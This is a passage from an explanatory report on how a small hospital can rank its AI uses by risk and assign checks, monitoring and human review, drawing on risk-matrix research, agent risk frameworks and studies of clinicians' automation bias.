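| Sepsis alert | No warning for a patient who is developing sepsis | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Visit notes | Wrong drug or dose in a signed note | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Billing codes | Plausible but wrong code on a claim | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| X-ray triage | Collapsed lung left low in the queue | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| No-show prediction | No reminder for a patient who then misses an appointment | 2 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
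| Policy chatbot | Wrong answer about a hospital rule | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

The sepsis alert gets a high detection rating because a missing alert gives the nurse nothing to question. A wrong dose in a note is on the screen when the doctor signs, so the doctor might catch it. The radiologist will eventually read the image of the collapsed lung, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

The sepsis alert scores highest, with visit notes and billing codes tied for second. Billing codes score higher than X-ray triage, although a coding error costs money and a delayed X-ray could kill a patient. Wrong codes are so common and so hard to spot that their frequency and detection ratings outweigh the difference in severity. This is one of several known flaws in scores calculated by multiplying ratings.

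*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, which uses more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to define 29 groups of weaknesses. For each group, it combines likelihood and impact, adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and setting, and then runs simulations to estimate how much the score might vary. A large firm with risk analysts might find this useful. The example hospital has no data scientist to run it, and the hospital's estimates of likelihood would be too rough to justify the extra calculation.

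### What agents add

An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending messages, changing records or placing orders. With the hospital's present systems, most errors reach a patient only through something a person does or fails to do. An agent's error can take effect before anyone has seen it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, therefore score agents on twelve dimensions, from 1 for low risk to 3 for high. Four of them cover what distinguishes an agent most clearly from software that only advises:

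| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts, and a person can intervene | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out whole transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems or other domains |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |

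The other eight include how many people an error could affect, how long the agent keeps information in memory, whether it controls other agents, and how sensitive its data is. The assessor places the agent on a separate five-level autonomy scale, which runs from a tool that acts only on command to an agent that a person can merely observe.

A score of 3 on any dimension, or the top autonomy level, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Otherwise, a 2 on any dimension puts it in Tier 2, and a 1 on every dimension puts it in Tier 1. The framework also uses an average score, with a cut-off of 1.5, but the average never changes the result because it can reach 1.5 only if some dimension has scored 2 or more. In practice, ARC therefore assigns tiers by individual ratings rather than the average. Liu and colleagues chose this approach so that several low scores could not hide one serious risk.

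The drawback is that few systems receive a low rank. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and placed four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Decision support tools averaged only 1.42, but reached Tier 3 because some of them use regulated data. In a hospital, this one dimension would determine almost every system's tier. The five uses in the example that handle patient information would all be in Tier 3, and their full checks would take 490 hours. Only the policy chatbot would rank lower, in Tier 2. The four dimensions in the table would be more useful to a hospital, because its systems are likely to differ on them.

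Suppose an update lets the visit-note tool file its notes and order follow-up tests without waiting for the doctor. The tool's autonomy, authority and reach all increase, and a wrong test order may be hard to reverse once someone has drawn the blood. The detection rating, one of the ratings the hospital multiplies to get a score, might rise from 3 to 5 because nobody reads the note before it takes effect. That would raise the tool's score from 60 to 100, above the sepsis alert's score.

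There is little evidence for ARC. Its scores illustrate typical deployments and do not come from assessments of real systems, so they cannot show whether two assessors would agree or whether Tier 3 agents do more harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) also recommends ranking uses partly by how reversible their errors are, but does not test the proposal empirically.

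Data on what agents do gives some support to the choice of dimensions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents took through the company's Claude models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Autonomy and risk did not always go together. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while those that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. An organisation that ranked agents by autonomy alone would put the reminder agents above the riskier medical-records agents.

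The same research suggests that autonomy changes with use. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them were still paying attention. But a hospital that scores an agent's autonomy when it arrives may find the score too low a year later. All these figures come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, and Claude did the classifying.

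### Choosing a method

Some methods take more staff time than a small organisation has. The estimates below are for ranking the hospital's six uses. They assume that one person spends ten minutes per use on a gate, two people spend half an hour on a materiality ladder, and three people spend an hour on multiplied scores. For the Canadian questionnaire, they assume three minutes for each of the 106 questions and a team of three, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise.

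| Method | Staff hours | Consistency | Defence to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no gate | 1 | High if the question is concrete, lower for phrases such as "principal basis" | Easy to explain, but says nothing about order within a tier |
| Canadian questionnaire | 95 | Fixed answers and weights, though some answers are subjective | Published method and a full record of answers |
| Materiality ladder | 6 | Depends on shared examples and written reasons | Strong in banking, where supervisors use the same terms |
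| Multiplied scores | 18 | Depends on clear descriptions of each rating | Shows the reasoning for each failure, but the numbers look more precise than they are |

The full questionnaire would use almost a quarter of the hospital's annual hours before anyone had tested a system. It suits a government department that assesses one large project and has to publish the result. A small financial firm would do better with a ladder like Jersey's, because it could show an inspector its reasons next to the regulator's own descriptions. A hospital with many different uses gets the most from a concrete gate that protects the uses where an error could be fatal, followed by multiplied scores to rank the rest.

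Whichever method it uses, the organisation should record its reasons along with the result. An inspector who asks why the billing system went untested will learn little from the number 60. It would be much more useful to read that a wrong code costs money, that a clerk reviews each code, and that two other systems could kill a patient.

### The example hospital's order

The hospital assigns tiers by multiplied score, with one exception. Any use with a severity rating of 5 goes in the top tier whatever its score, and two uses have that rating.

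| Use | Score | Rank by score alone | Rank with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| X-ray triage | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Visit notes | 60 | 2 (tied) | 3 (tied) |
| Billing codes | 60 | 2 (tied) | 3 (tied) |
| No-show prediction | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy chatbot | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The new order is closer to that of *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, which sorts hospital AI into five tiers by risk score. From lowest to highest, its examples are appointment reminders, medical transcription, AI-assisted radiology screening, the prediction of deterioration in intensive care, and sepsis systems that intervene semi-autonomously. Radiology ranks above transcription, as it does in the hospital's list once the gate applies. The paper's placements are also judgements, so the agreement is only modest support for the new order.

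The gate changes which checks the hospital has time for. If the hospital ranked the systems by score alone, it would first check the sepsis alert, visit notes and billing codes, which takes 360 hours. The X-ray check would not fit into the remaining 40 hours, but the no-show and chatbot checks would fill them exactly. Only the X-ray system would go unchecked, even though its failure could kill someone.

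With the gate, the sepsis and X-ray checks come first and take 260 hours. Visit notes and billing codes are still tied, and the remaining 140 hours are enough to check only one of them. The hospital chooses the notes because an error there can injure a patient, which brings the total to 380 hours. The chatbot check takes another 10. That leaves 10 hours for the billing and no-show systems, neither of which gets a full check this year.

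## Checking the ranking for errors

The hospital's plan uses 18 ratings, three for each of its six uses, and one wrong rating could lead the hospital to spend 100 hours checking the wrong system. The way the method combines the ratings can also put the systems in the wrong order, even if every rating is correct.

### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a grid with frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Staff place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or label gives the risk's priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) compared these priorities with calculated risk, which is numerical frequency multiplied by numerical severity. It found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%.

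Coarse bands cause much of the error, since two risks in the same cell get the same label however far apart they are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used a matrix to rate twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The calculated risks in the lowest band ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

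A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. It rates a risk high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.45 | Medium | 0.41 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | High | 0.30 |

X's expected loss is about a third larger than Y's, but Y gets priority. X's severity is just below the cutoff, and the ranking gives no extra credit for X's very high probability.

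The gap can be much wider. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak ranks higher because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

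Moving the cuts would not solve this. A higher probability can make up for a lower severity, so risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the cells of a grid have straight edges. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through the proof, explains that Cox therefore set the modest standard that every risk in the top band should be larger than every risk in the bottom band. Even this requires a middle band, because when a top cell and a bottom cell share an edge, some risks in the bottom cell are always larger than some in the top cell. A hospital that sorts its systems only into "full check" and "no check" should expect mistakes near the line.

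Matrices do worst when frequency and severity move in opposite directions. In Cox's example, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, the two always add up to a fixed number, such as 0.75. A risk with frequency 0.7 and severity 0.05 then has an expected loss of 0.035 and gets a medium rating, while one with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and gets a low rating. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low risk, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations have usually worked hard to make their most serious failures rare.

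### Why multiplied ratings have no fixed meaning

The example hospital multiplied ratings instead of using a grid, but its ratings from 1 to 5 are only ranks. They show which of two failures is more frequent or more severe, but not by how much. On the hospital's frequency scale, a 4 means about once a month and a 2 means about once a year, so a failure rated 4 is about twelve times as frequent as one rated 2, not twice as frequent. Severity is even harder to express as a ratio. Multiplying treats death, rated 5, as five-thirds as bad as temporary harm, rated 3, which nobody on the team believes.

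The order therefore depends on which numbers the team assigned to its descriptions. Suppose the hospital keeps its severity descriptions but labels them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of several schemes that Krisper lists. X-ray triage then scores 144, visit notes 120 and billing codes 80. The X-ray tool moves from fourth place to second, although nobody has changed their mind about any system. Muhammad and colleagues make a similar choice in CORTEX, which uses an exponential function to weight the worst outcomes more heavily, but somebody still has to decide how steep the function should be.

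Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe two further problems with scores based on the common 1-to-10 scales. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as scores, and a score of 60 can come from 24 different combinations of ratings, which may call for quite different responses. A one-point disagreement also changes some scores more than others. For example, a failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for detection scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

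### The case for keeping a rough method

A rough method that everyone shares may still be better than none. Without scores, the hours could go to the department head who argues hardest or to the system that failed most recently. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and quick ranking as strengths of risk matrices, but it also states that ratings tend to vary significantly between raters.

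There is some evidence for this defence. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81) in the blood transfusion data, a condition under which Cox predicted trouble. Yet the matrix did not place any of the twelve real infections in a higher band than one with a larger calculated risk. Such reversals appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added four invented cases to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. The test was mild, though, because none of the real infections fell in the top two bands, where mistakes would matter most.

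*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public compared flood risks. In the first, people with a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph of text, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, matrices did modestly better than text once the score included simpler questions. Changing the labels helped far more. When each step on the scale meant a fivefold increase, people who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4 comparisons right, and those who saw 1 to 5 got 7.6. The participants were reading ratings, not assigning them, but the result suggests that the hospital should at least print "about 12 a year" beside a frequency rating of 4.

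Krisper would have teams replace ranks with estimated ranges for real quantities, then run simulations. A hospital with no data scientist would find this difficult. The existing scores are probably good enough to separate the sepsis alert, at 80, from the policy chatbot, at 12, but they are a poor basis for choosing between systems that score 60 and 45.

### The riskiest system and the next hour

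The hospital can't decide where to spend its time from a risk ranking alone, even a perfect one. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) defines the best choice as the option that reduces risk most within the budget, so a manager needs to know how much each option would reduce risk and what it would cost. A check on a very risky system is worth little if the hospital can't change the system's settings and would keep using it whatever the check found.

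The severity gate, which kept the X-ray tool from going unchecked, is a partial fix. It reserves hours for potentially fatal uses before any go to other uses, and it requires no estimates beyond the severity rating.

The gate's weakness is that it ignores how rare a failure is. On a three-by-three grid, only one colouring satisfies all of Cox's rules, and it puts the rarest failures in the lowest band even when they are fatal. An organisation that uses a gate deliberately departs from that result. This is defensible because death is irreversible and staff have little experience from which to estimate how often rare failures happen.

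When the hospital has usable estimates, it can rank checks by the risk they remove per hour. For each check, it multiplies the estimated yearly harm from the use by the share the check would remove, then divides by the hours the check takes. Comparing deaths with billing errors requires a common unit, so the invented figures below count a death or permanent injury as 100 points and a substantial financial loss as 1. The hospital's leaders have to choose such values because they can't be derived from statistics.

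| Use | Expected harm a year | Harm a full check removes | Hours | Harm removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage | 60 | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Visit notes | 60 | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |
| Sepsis alert | 100 | 32 | 160 | 0.20 |
| Billing codes | 20 | 8 | 80 | 0.10 |
| No-show prediction | 3 | 1.5 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Policy chatbot | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.02 |

The sepsis alert is the riskiest system, but an hour spent checking the X-ray tool removes more harm. The first three checks take 380 hours, and the chatbot check fits into the remaining 20. These are the same checks that the gate produced, and they remove about 92 points of harm, compared with 72 if the hospital follows the multiplied scores.

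The estimates are guesses, so it helps to see how wrong they can be before the plan changes. If the X-ray check removed only half as much harm, the plan would still beat the alternative, 77 points to 72. The plan is more sensitive to the sepsis figure. Suppose the vendor has locked the alert's threshold, and a check could remove only 4 points, mostly by changing how nurses respond. The hospital would then do better to skip that check and run the other five, which take 340 hours. Good vendor evidence could also change the order by reducing the hours a check needs.

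### How far raters agree

People who rate the same risk separately often disagree. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure activities vastly different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced this variation to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which more training may not remove.

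Closer agreement is possible when the question is narrow. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls in 30 cases on a scale from 0 to 3. They chose the same level 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. The paper treats this as stable enough for its purpose, but a four-level scale leaves little room for larger differences, and a single level can move a hospital system past a gate. Some disagreements arose because a document described a safeguard without showing that anything enforced it. Hospital staff could disagree in the same way about whether doctors actually correct the AI's notes.

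Experts also disagree about legal categories. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts assigned two AI tools to the risk levels in the European Union's AI law. All five judged a hiring tool to be high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The answer depended on a rule about biometric categorisation, and two experts said the documentation alone did not support applying it.

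Experts may disagree most about the most serious cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI replies about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies, and disagreement was concentrated on the most serious items. The experts rated individual replies, not whole systems, so the figure does not apply directly to tiers. But they disagreed because they took different clinical approaches, and averaging their ratings would have hidden that.

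Examples can help with misunderstandings, if not with differences in values. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched or logged how 78 employees of a large company classified AI systems under the European law. The employees had trouble with legal definitions and the law's scope, and clear explanations with practical examples made the task easier. A hospital could add one example from its own wards to each rating.

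### Cheap tests of the hospital's own scores

The hospital can measure disagreement by having two people score every use before they discuss it. At ten minutes per use, this takes two hours of staff time. *Beyond the Mandate*, a 2026 study of threats to AI payment agents, offers a useful design. It gave each rater two practice cases, then asked only for the individual ratings and calculated the scores afterwards, so that nobody could adjust their ratings to place a threat in a particular band.

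The two scorers should keep their original ratings. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, but the team then agreed on a common score and did not formally record the differences, so a later reader can't tell which scores were compromises. At the hospital, the scorers don't need to discuss a one-point difference on the chatbot, but if they disagree about whether an X-ray delay could be fatal, they should discuss it and ask the radiologist.

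Another test is to change each rating by one point and see what moves. The hospital's 18 ratings allow 32 such changes, since four ratings are already at the maximum. A spreadsheet can run them all in a few minutes. With the gate in place, only six of them alter which systems get a full check:

- Five put billing codes ahead of visit notes, for example by lowering the detection rating for notes from 3 to 2.
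- One lowers the severity of the X-ray failure from 5 to 4, which takes the tool out of the top tier and leaves it unchecked.

The no-show predictor's and the chatbot's places in the ranking are secure, so the team can stop arguing about them and spend its time on the evidence for the notes, billing and X-ray severity systems.

The hospital should also compare its tiers with recorded incidents. Shebl and colleagues did this for two hospital teams in Britain that had scored possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The teams had also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This doesn't prove the teams' frequencies wrong, because there were few incidents and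 staff probably reported only some of them. The missing category matters more, because a failure that nobody lists gets no score.

An incident log with few or no entries is weak evidence that a system is safe. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because organisations that catch a problem early may never make it public. Even so, a hospital should not move a system down a tier for lack of incidents unless somebody has been looking for them, though a serious incident is a good reason to move it up. This matters most for the sepsis alert, because when it fails to warn staff, they see nothing to report.

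### Systems that could fail together

Scores for separate systems can't show what happens if several fail at once. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this as a limitation of matrices, noting that no particular number of low risks adds up to a medium one. Adding the hospital's scores for visit notes, billing codes and the chatbot would give 132, but that total would provide no more information than the separate scores.

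These three systems use the same language model, which could make them fail at the same time. Suppose each has one bad week a year. All three bad weeks would coincide about once in 2,700 years if they were independent, and every year if the shared model caused them all. The number of system failures would be the same in both cases, but in the second, doctors would be writing notes by hand in the same week that clerks were coding every claim from scratch. A hospital with enough spare staff for one of these problems may not have enough for both.

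The Federal Reserve counts anything that could affect several models at once as part of a bank's aggregate risk, so the hospital can look beyond shared models and also sort its list by hosting company and data source. The sepsis alert and the no-show predictor are unrelated products, but both might stop working if the record system's data feed failed. Each shared dependency then gets its own line, which lists the uses that rely on it and what staff would do if they all stopped today. Those uses, as a group, should rank at least as high as the riskiest one, and higher if nobody knows what staff would do.

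### Owners who score low to avoid work

The person responsible for a use knows it best, but also has a reason to score it low, because a high score brings tests, meetings and paperwork. Krisper notes that in car safety, lowering one borderline score can move a product down a safety class and halve the development effort. At the example hospital, a radiology manager could spare the department a 100-hour check by changing one severity rating from 5 to 4. The manager may do this in good faith, since people who see a tool work well every day may underrate its failures.

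Colour-coded bands can add to the temptation. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on risk communication, found that people preferred to move risks from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. A manager might therefore favour a small improvement that moves a system from red to amber over a larger one that leaves it red.

Banking regulators deal with the conflict of interest through "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by objective, independent experts who have the skill to question a model and enough standing to get changes made. A 90-bed hospital has no separate team for this, but it can split the work. The owner supplies the facts, such as how many images the tool handles and who reads them at night, and a colleague from another department assigns the ratings. The billing manager could rate the X-ray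 tool with the radiologist's help, and a ward nurse could rate the billing system.

The hospital should also require a written reason for any later reduction, and have someone other than the owner approve it. The reason should be something another person can check, such as "The vendor now flags unread images after 30 minutes, and we tested this in March." "No problems so far" does not meet that standard, especially if nobody was recording problems. Some owners will instead want to score high to get help from the two IT staff, so the same rule should apply to increases. The exception is a serious incident, which should move a system up at once, with the written reason and approval to follow.

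## Assigning controls and human review to each tier

After ranking its systems, the example hospital has to decide who does what for each one. The sepsis alert and the X-ray tool form the top tier because their failures can kill. Visit notes and billing codes, which both scored 60, form the middle tier. The no-show predictor and the policy chatbot form the bottom tier.

| Control | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
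|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | A named person on every shift, with a written fallback | A named person in working hours, with a written fallback | The owner |
| Limits on use | Only the patients, staff and tasks in the intended-use statement | The same | The same |
| Problem reports | Someone reads them the same day | Someone reads them weekly | Someone reads them monthly |
| Full check | Always | In order of rank, as hours allow | No, but staff try a few cases |
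| Review of outputs | A clinician decides what to do about every output | A person approves every output | No routine review |
| Monitoring | Monthly search for cases the system missed | Quarterly recheck of a random sample | Yearly look at a few outputs |

The top tier needs a search for missed cases because a review of outputs cannot include an alert that never appeared. For a sepsis alert system, someone has to start from the month's diagnoses and check whether an alert came in time for each one.

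### What the controls cost and which to buy first

The three most important full checks take 380 of the hospital's 400 hours. The chatbot check would prevent very little harm, so the hospital could drop it and use the other 20 hours for controls that cover all six uses. The split below is an estimate.

| Control | What it prevents | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop, limits on use, problem reports | A fault that continues after someone has noticed it, or use on patients outside the intended group | 5 for all six uses |
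| Monitoring | A decline that nobody notices | 15 for all six uses |
| Full checks | Faults that affect many outputs, such as a badly set threshold | 380 for three uses |
| Review of outputs | Single errors that reach a patient or an insurer | None of the 400, but several hours a day of doctors' and clerks' time |

The hospital should put the controls in the first row in place first. They take about 50 minutes per use, most of it spent writing down who can switch the system off and what staff do without it. For the sepsis alert, the fallback might be that nurses score vital signs by hand. Monitoring should come next because it takes little time and covers systems that will not get a full check this year. The 15 hours for monitoring cover 40 minutes a month on sepsis patients, 10 minutes a month on collapsed lungs, half an hour a quarter on 15 notes, another half hour a quarter on 15 billing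 codes, and half an hour a year on each bottom-tier use. The hospital should then do full checks in order of rank.

An agent that can take irreversible actions needs its controls added in a different sequence. If it can order drugs by itself, a person should approve each order from the first day, because switching the agent off later does not help a patient who has already received the wrong drug.

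Review of outputs looks free in this budget because other departments pay for it. It is often the most expensive control of all.

### Four ways to involve a person

A person can review every output before it takes effect, review only the outputs that a rule or software has flagged, review a random sample, or hold the power to stop the system. Policy papers often use broader labels. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a person "in the loop", who corrects outputs as they arrive, for medium- and high-risk uses, and a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in when needed, for low-risk uses. A person "in command" keeps final authority over the whole system. These labels do not specify how much work the reviewer must do. In one of the paper's on-the-loop examples, an AI system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the ones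 it cannot handle to a reviewer, whose workload depends on how many it passes on.

The visit notes illustrate the difference in workload between full review and sampling. Suppose the hospital's doctors produce 200 notes a day, each review takes two minutes, 2% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Reviewing every note takes 400 minutes (6.7 hours) a day, and on average reviewers catch 2.4 of the four serious errors and miss 1.6. Reviewing a random 10% sample takes 40 minutes, but the sample contains only 0.4 serious errors on average, so reviewers catch an average of 0.24 a day.

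To use flagged review, the hospital needs to know how accurate the flags are. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested software that compares a draft note with the transcript of the visit. The most sensitive practical method flagged 36.9% of notes with a fact deliberately removed and 6.2% of complete notes. If all the hospital's errors were omissions, such a checker would flag about 1.5 of the four bad notes and 12 of the 196 good ones.

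| Method | Notes read a day | Time a day | Serious errors caught | Serious errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every note | 200 | 6.7 hours | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Flagged notes | 14 | 27 minutes | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Random 10% | 20 | 40 minutes | 0.24 | 3.76 |
| Power to stop only | 0 | Almost none | 0 | 4 |

With 20 doctors each spending 20 minutes a day checking ten notes, full review takes about 1,670 hours over 250 working days. That is more than four times the total hours the hospital has budgeted for checking AI, so full review is feasible only because the doctors do it themselves.

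The 2% may be too low. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis had physicians rate 356 drafts from a two-month pilot in 2024. The physicians judged that 5.3% contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, the hospital would have nearly 11 such drafts a day, and more than four would get past full review.

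Vendors may quote error rates per sentence, which look much lower than rates per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. Of these sentences, 1.47% contained invented material, and 44% of those inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about 0.65% of all sentences. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one such invention.

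### What flags and samples are good for

In the example, flagged review catches more than five times as many errors per hour of reading as full review, but it misses the errors that the software doesn't flag. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a language model checked a note against its transcript. Given a flawed note and a correct version, these checkers scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Chance would give 50%. A checker that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did better, but it still missed most omissions, and its thresholds did not carry over to notes from real products. Fox and colleagues, who run a checker of this kind in their own business, also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often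 as other errors. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful for finding omissions.

A simulation of benefit payments supports combining review of flagged cases with ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modelled reviews of American food assistance and counted how many jurisdictions could reduce their errors to a target. With a weak detector, reviewing only the flagged cases got 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. With a detector that caught every error it was able to detect, reviewing only the flagged cases still got just 21 there, because only ordinary review could find the remaining types of error.

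Reviewing a random sample of notes hardly reduces errors, but it lets the hospital estimate how often they occur. In a month of 20 working days, a 10% sample covers 400 notes, in which reviewers would find about five serious errors. That gives an observed rate of about 1.25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 2.9%. To estimate the true rate, the hospital has to divide the observed rate by the reviewers' 60% catch rate, so it needs to know that catch rate.

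The measurement prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, or 20 bad drafts a day. In a five-day week, the sample would contain about six serious errors, compared with one in a normal week. If the named person stops the tool at the end of that week instead of at a quarterly review 12 weeks later, doctors avoid about 960 extra bad drafts.

The hospital cannot spare the 167 hours a year that this sample would take. Its own sample of 15 notes a quarter is a much weaker test. Even if all 60 notes in a year were free of errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

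Editing records can supplement human review with little extra effort. At Davis, the vendor reported how many words doctors changed in each draft. Of 960 notes with this figure, 14.9% had no edits, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. An unedited note may be correct, since the doctors found no fault with 68% of the drafts they rated. But if a doctor who used to leave one note in seven unedited now leaves most of them that way, someone should ask why. Taylor and colleagues also found that logging a rating took a median of 38 seconds, although most doctors rated fewer notes than they were asked to.

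### How long a review should take

The two-minute review was an assumption, and a simple model can show whether it is long enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each extra minute finds the same share of the remaining errors. If two minutes catch 60% of errors, another two catch 60% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 84%. At the hospital, the first two minutes would catch 2.4 errors a day and the next two would catch 0.96, leaving 0.64 undetected. These four-minute reviews would take 13.3 hours a day.

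The best length depends on what a missed error costs. In Lijo's model,

*best checking time = k × ln(q ÷ t)*, where *t = k ÷ (c − r)*

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an existing error, *q* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* is the loss from a missed error and *r* is the effort to fix one found in time, with *c* and *r* measured in minutes of work. The threshold *t* is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. A 60% catch rate in two minutes implies that *k* is about 2.2 minutes. With *q* at 2%, two minutes is then the best length for a check if *c* exceeds *r* by about four and a half hours. If the difference is ten times as large, which seems plausible for a wrong dose, the best length is about seven minutes.

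Spending seven minutes checking each note would take 23 hours a day, so the hospital should look for ways to make checking faster, such as a tool that links each sentence of the note to the matching part of the recording. In the model, improving the drafts mostly saves time, while making them easier to check saves time and also reduces the number of errors missed.

The same model can be used to estimate when the hospital can stop checking. Using the four-and-a-half-hour figure, it can stop once the tool's serious error rate is below 0.8%. To be 95% confident of that, the hospital would need about 370 carefully checked notes in a row without a serious error. A tool with a 2% error rate would almost never pass this test. These estimates are rough because the model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that reviewers keep up a steady effort.

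### How well people catch AI errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so the size of the drop may not be the same with a real product.

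*From model failure to system harm* reports a larger study in which systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this loss.

More recent experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

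When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the sources themselves, the experiment does not prove that citations caused the difference. Still, a physician who treats a citation as proof could be easier to mislead than one who sees no citation.

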